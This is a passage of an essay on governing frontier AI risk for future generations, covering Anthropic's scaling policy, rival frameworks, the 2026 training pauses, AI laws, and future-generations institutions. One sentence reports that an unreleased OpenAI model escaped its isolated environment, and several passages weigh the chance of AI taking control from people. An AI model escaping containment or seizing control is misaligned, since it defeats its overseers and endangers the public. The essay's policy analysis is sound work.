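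Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It says "this situation has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. A company that relies on this argument needs evidence about its rivals, and Anthropic requires something similar of itself. If it thinks AI systems such as its own impose a high risk, and it justifies continuing partly because rivals would impose that risk anyway, it must publish an analysis of those rivals and say what it has done to encourage regulation.

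Two firmer promises remain, both about models that could replace Anthropic's own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly has no close competitor, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies when one careless rival is close behind, the case developers usually cite as their reason to continue. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it hasn't promised one.

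The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic is now "basically giving up on hard commitments" but prefers that it do so openly. Openness helps living people, who can respond by pressing for laws, more than it helps people born in 2090, who need commitments that last longer than the 29 months these did.

The policy also does not ensure that future people benefit or are represented. Anthropic promises to explain whether benefits to the world justify the risks it imposes, a kind of test that Hansson rejected. It could pass this test by counting cures for today's patients, without showing that anyone born in 2090 would gain from an early launch. The chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,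 must also approve. Outside reviewers can criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public, but nobody has the job of objecting on behalf of future people.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both list dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and specify the safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. Neither gives an acceptable chance of catastrophe. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which puts a disaster that society could recover from in the same class as extinction. It also kept the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

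### The pauses of 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported that OpenAI again paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it called a real competitive cost.

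On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and would start training its next one in January instead of November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained system to research future ones. No accident prompted the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the share price jumped on the news.

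These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals, but weak evidence about a ten-year pause, which would be almost 90 times as long as Anthropic's six weeks. Rivals can do little in six weeks, so a longer pause would be a much harder test of the fear that they would take over.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not be built safely, "we would stop". This sets a limit but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, because someone can believe that safe AI is possible and still launch a system with a 20% risk.

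Amodei also objects to picturing AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, since the risk depends on how people build it. He is right, and this makes an early launch harder to defend, since waiting may change the odds. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts more than argues that careful work will make the risk very small.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would raise the limits as safety methods improve, and would let developers pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. According to Free Press Journal, they conclude that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future,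 and that every leading developer should be willing to promise the same. This promise addresses a loss of control that later people could never reverse. But nobody would knowingly choose to lose control, so the hard decision is whether to build a system that has, say, a 10% chance of taking it. The promise would settle that only if OpenAI also named the highest probability it would accept.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a way for them to do so. In November 2026, Altman wrote that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

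### What AI laws require

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread widely and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because many people use the models or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A permanent loss of human control would fit this definition, and so would a large but repairable cyberattack. Developers must assess and reduce such risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and can ask them to withdraw a model.

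The Act sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying it must define their own criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead with a model only if it meets them.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation in late November. New York has passed a similar law. California's law lets a company take a very large risk as long as it describes its precautions truthfully and follows them.

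In September 2026 Anthropic and several other leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to police themselves. Amodei wants Congress to go further and require risk assessments, independent testing and limits on how fast AI improves itself. UA.News reports that his proposal would let a regulator ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. Such a ban would protect future people even if the law did not mention them.

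### Laws about future generations

Other legal texts mention future people, though not frontier AI specifically. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which governments promised to take account of people who do not yet exist. The declaration is a political commitment and creates no rights that a court could enforce.

The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of legal and human rights experts adopted in 2023, are much stricter. Under the Principles, human rights have no time limit. States must act against foreseeable threats to later people's rights without waiting for full scientific certainty, and must let representatives defend those rights. A government that accepted this could hardly allow a launch with a 20% transition risk. But the experts had no power to make law, so the Principles matter only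 as far as judges and governments find them persuasive. They also define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist", which leaves out the people whom extinction would prevent from being born, a difficulty contractualists also face.

In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled part of the country's climate law unconstitutional. The law allowed so much carbon dioxide before 2030 that people would have had to make drastic cuts afterwards, which would have restricted their freedom because almost everything people do involves fossil fuels. The judges objected that the law shifted this burden irreversibly into the future. They ordered parliament to set clearer targets for the years after 2030, and within months parliament moved its date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

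The court said that future generations do not yet have fundamental rights, although the German constitution gives the state a general duty to protect the natural foundations of life for them too. The case succeeded because some of the people who brought it were young and would themselves live under the later restrictions.

A similar case about AI would be harder to win. The German judges had an estimate of how much carbon dioxide the country could still emit, and could see that the law would use up most of it by 2030. No such estimate exists for AI risk, only forecasts from people without a track record. But the judges' reasoning fits a loss of human control quite well, since that would also take away the freedom of people who are now children.

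Wales has created an official to speak for people not yet born. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies, such as councils and health boards, to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies, reviews their decisions and publishes recommendations, which they must follow or give reasons for rejecting. The commissioner can't veto anything and has no authority over private companies.

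| Instrument | Is it binding? | Whom it protects | Who could enforce it for the unborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No, and the company can change it | The world in general | Nobody outside the company |
| EU AI Act | Yes | People in the EU, and society as a whole | The European Commission, indirectly |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, mostly on disclosure | The public | The state attorney general, indirectly |
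| White House accord | No | The public | Nobody |
| UN Declaration | No | People not yet born | Nobody |
| Maastricht Principles | No | Later people who will exist | Representatives, if a state allows it |
| German ruling | Yes, on the German state | Young people now alive | Living people whose own freedom is at stake |
| Welsh Act | Yes, on public bodies | Present and future people in Wales | A commissioner, by advice and publicity |

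### Do representatives change decisions?

In the best-known Welsh case, the government planned to spend more than £1 billion on a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport, and the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued against it. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road in 2019. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so he might have done the same without her. The courts have been less receptive. When campaigners used the Act to challenge a school closure, a High Court judge refused to hear the argument and described the Act's duties as vague and aspirational.

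In 2001, Israel's parliament gave its commissioner for future generations a stronger tool, the ability to delay a bill by asking for time to study it. Parliament didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, and a few years later reduced the office to a deputy's post under the general ombudsman. These few cases can't show how the same decisions would have gone without a representative, but they suggest that an office is easiest to remove when its power begins to inconvenience the government, since future people can't vote to keep it.

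The German ruling changed a national law, which none of these officials has clearly done. The case depended on living plaintiffs who shared an interest with people born after them. The six-year-old who would gain about nine expected years of life from a ten-year pause is in a similar position on AI. Courts already recognise her rights, and a lawyer who won a pause on her behalf would also make the world safer for people born in 2090.
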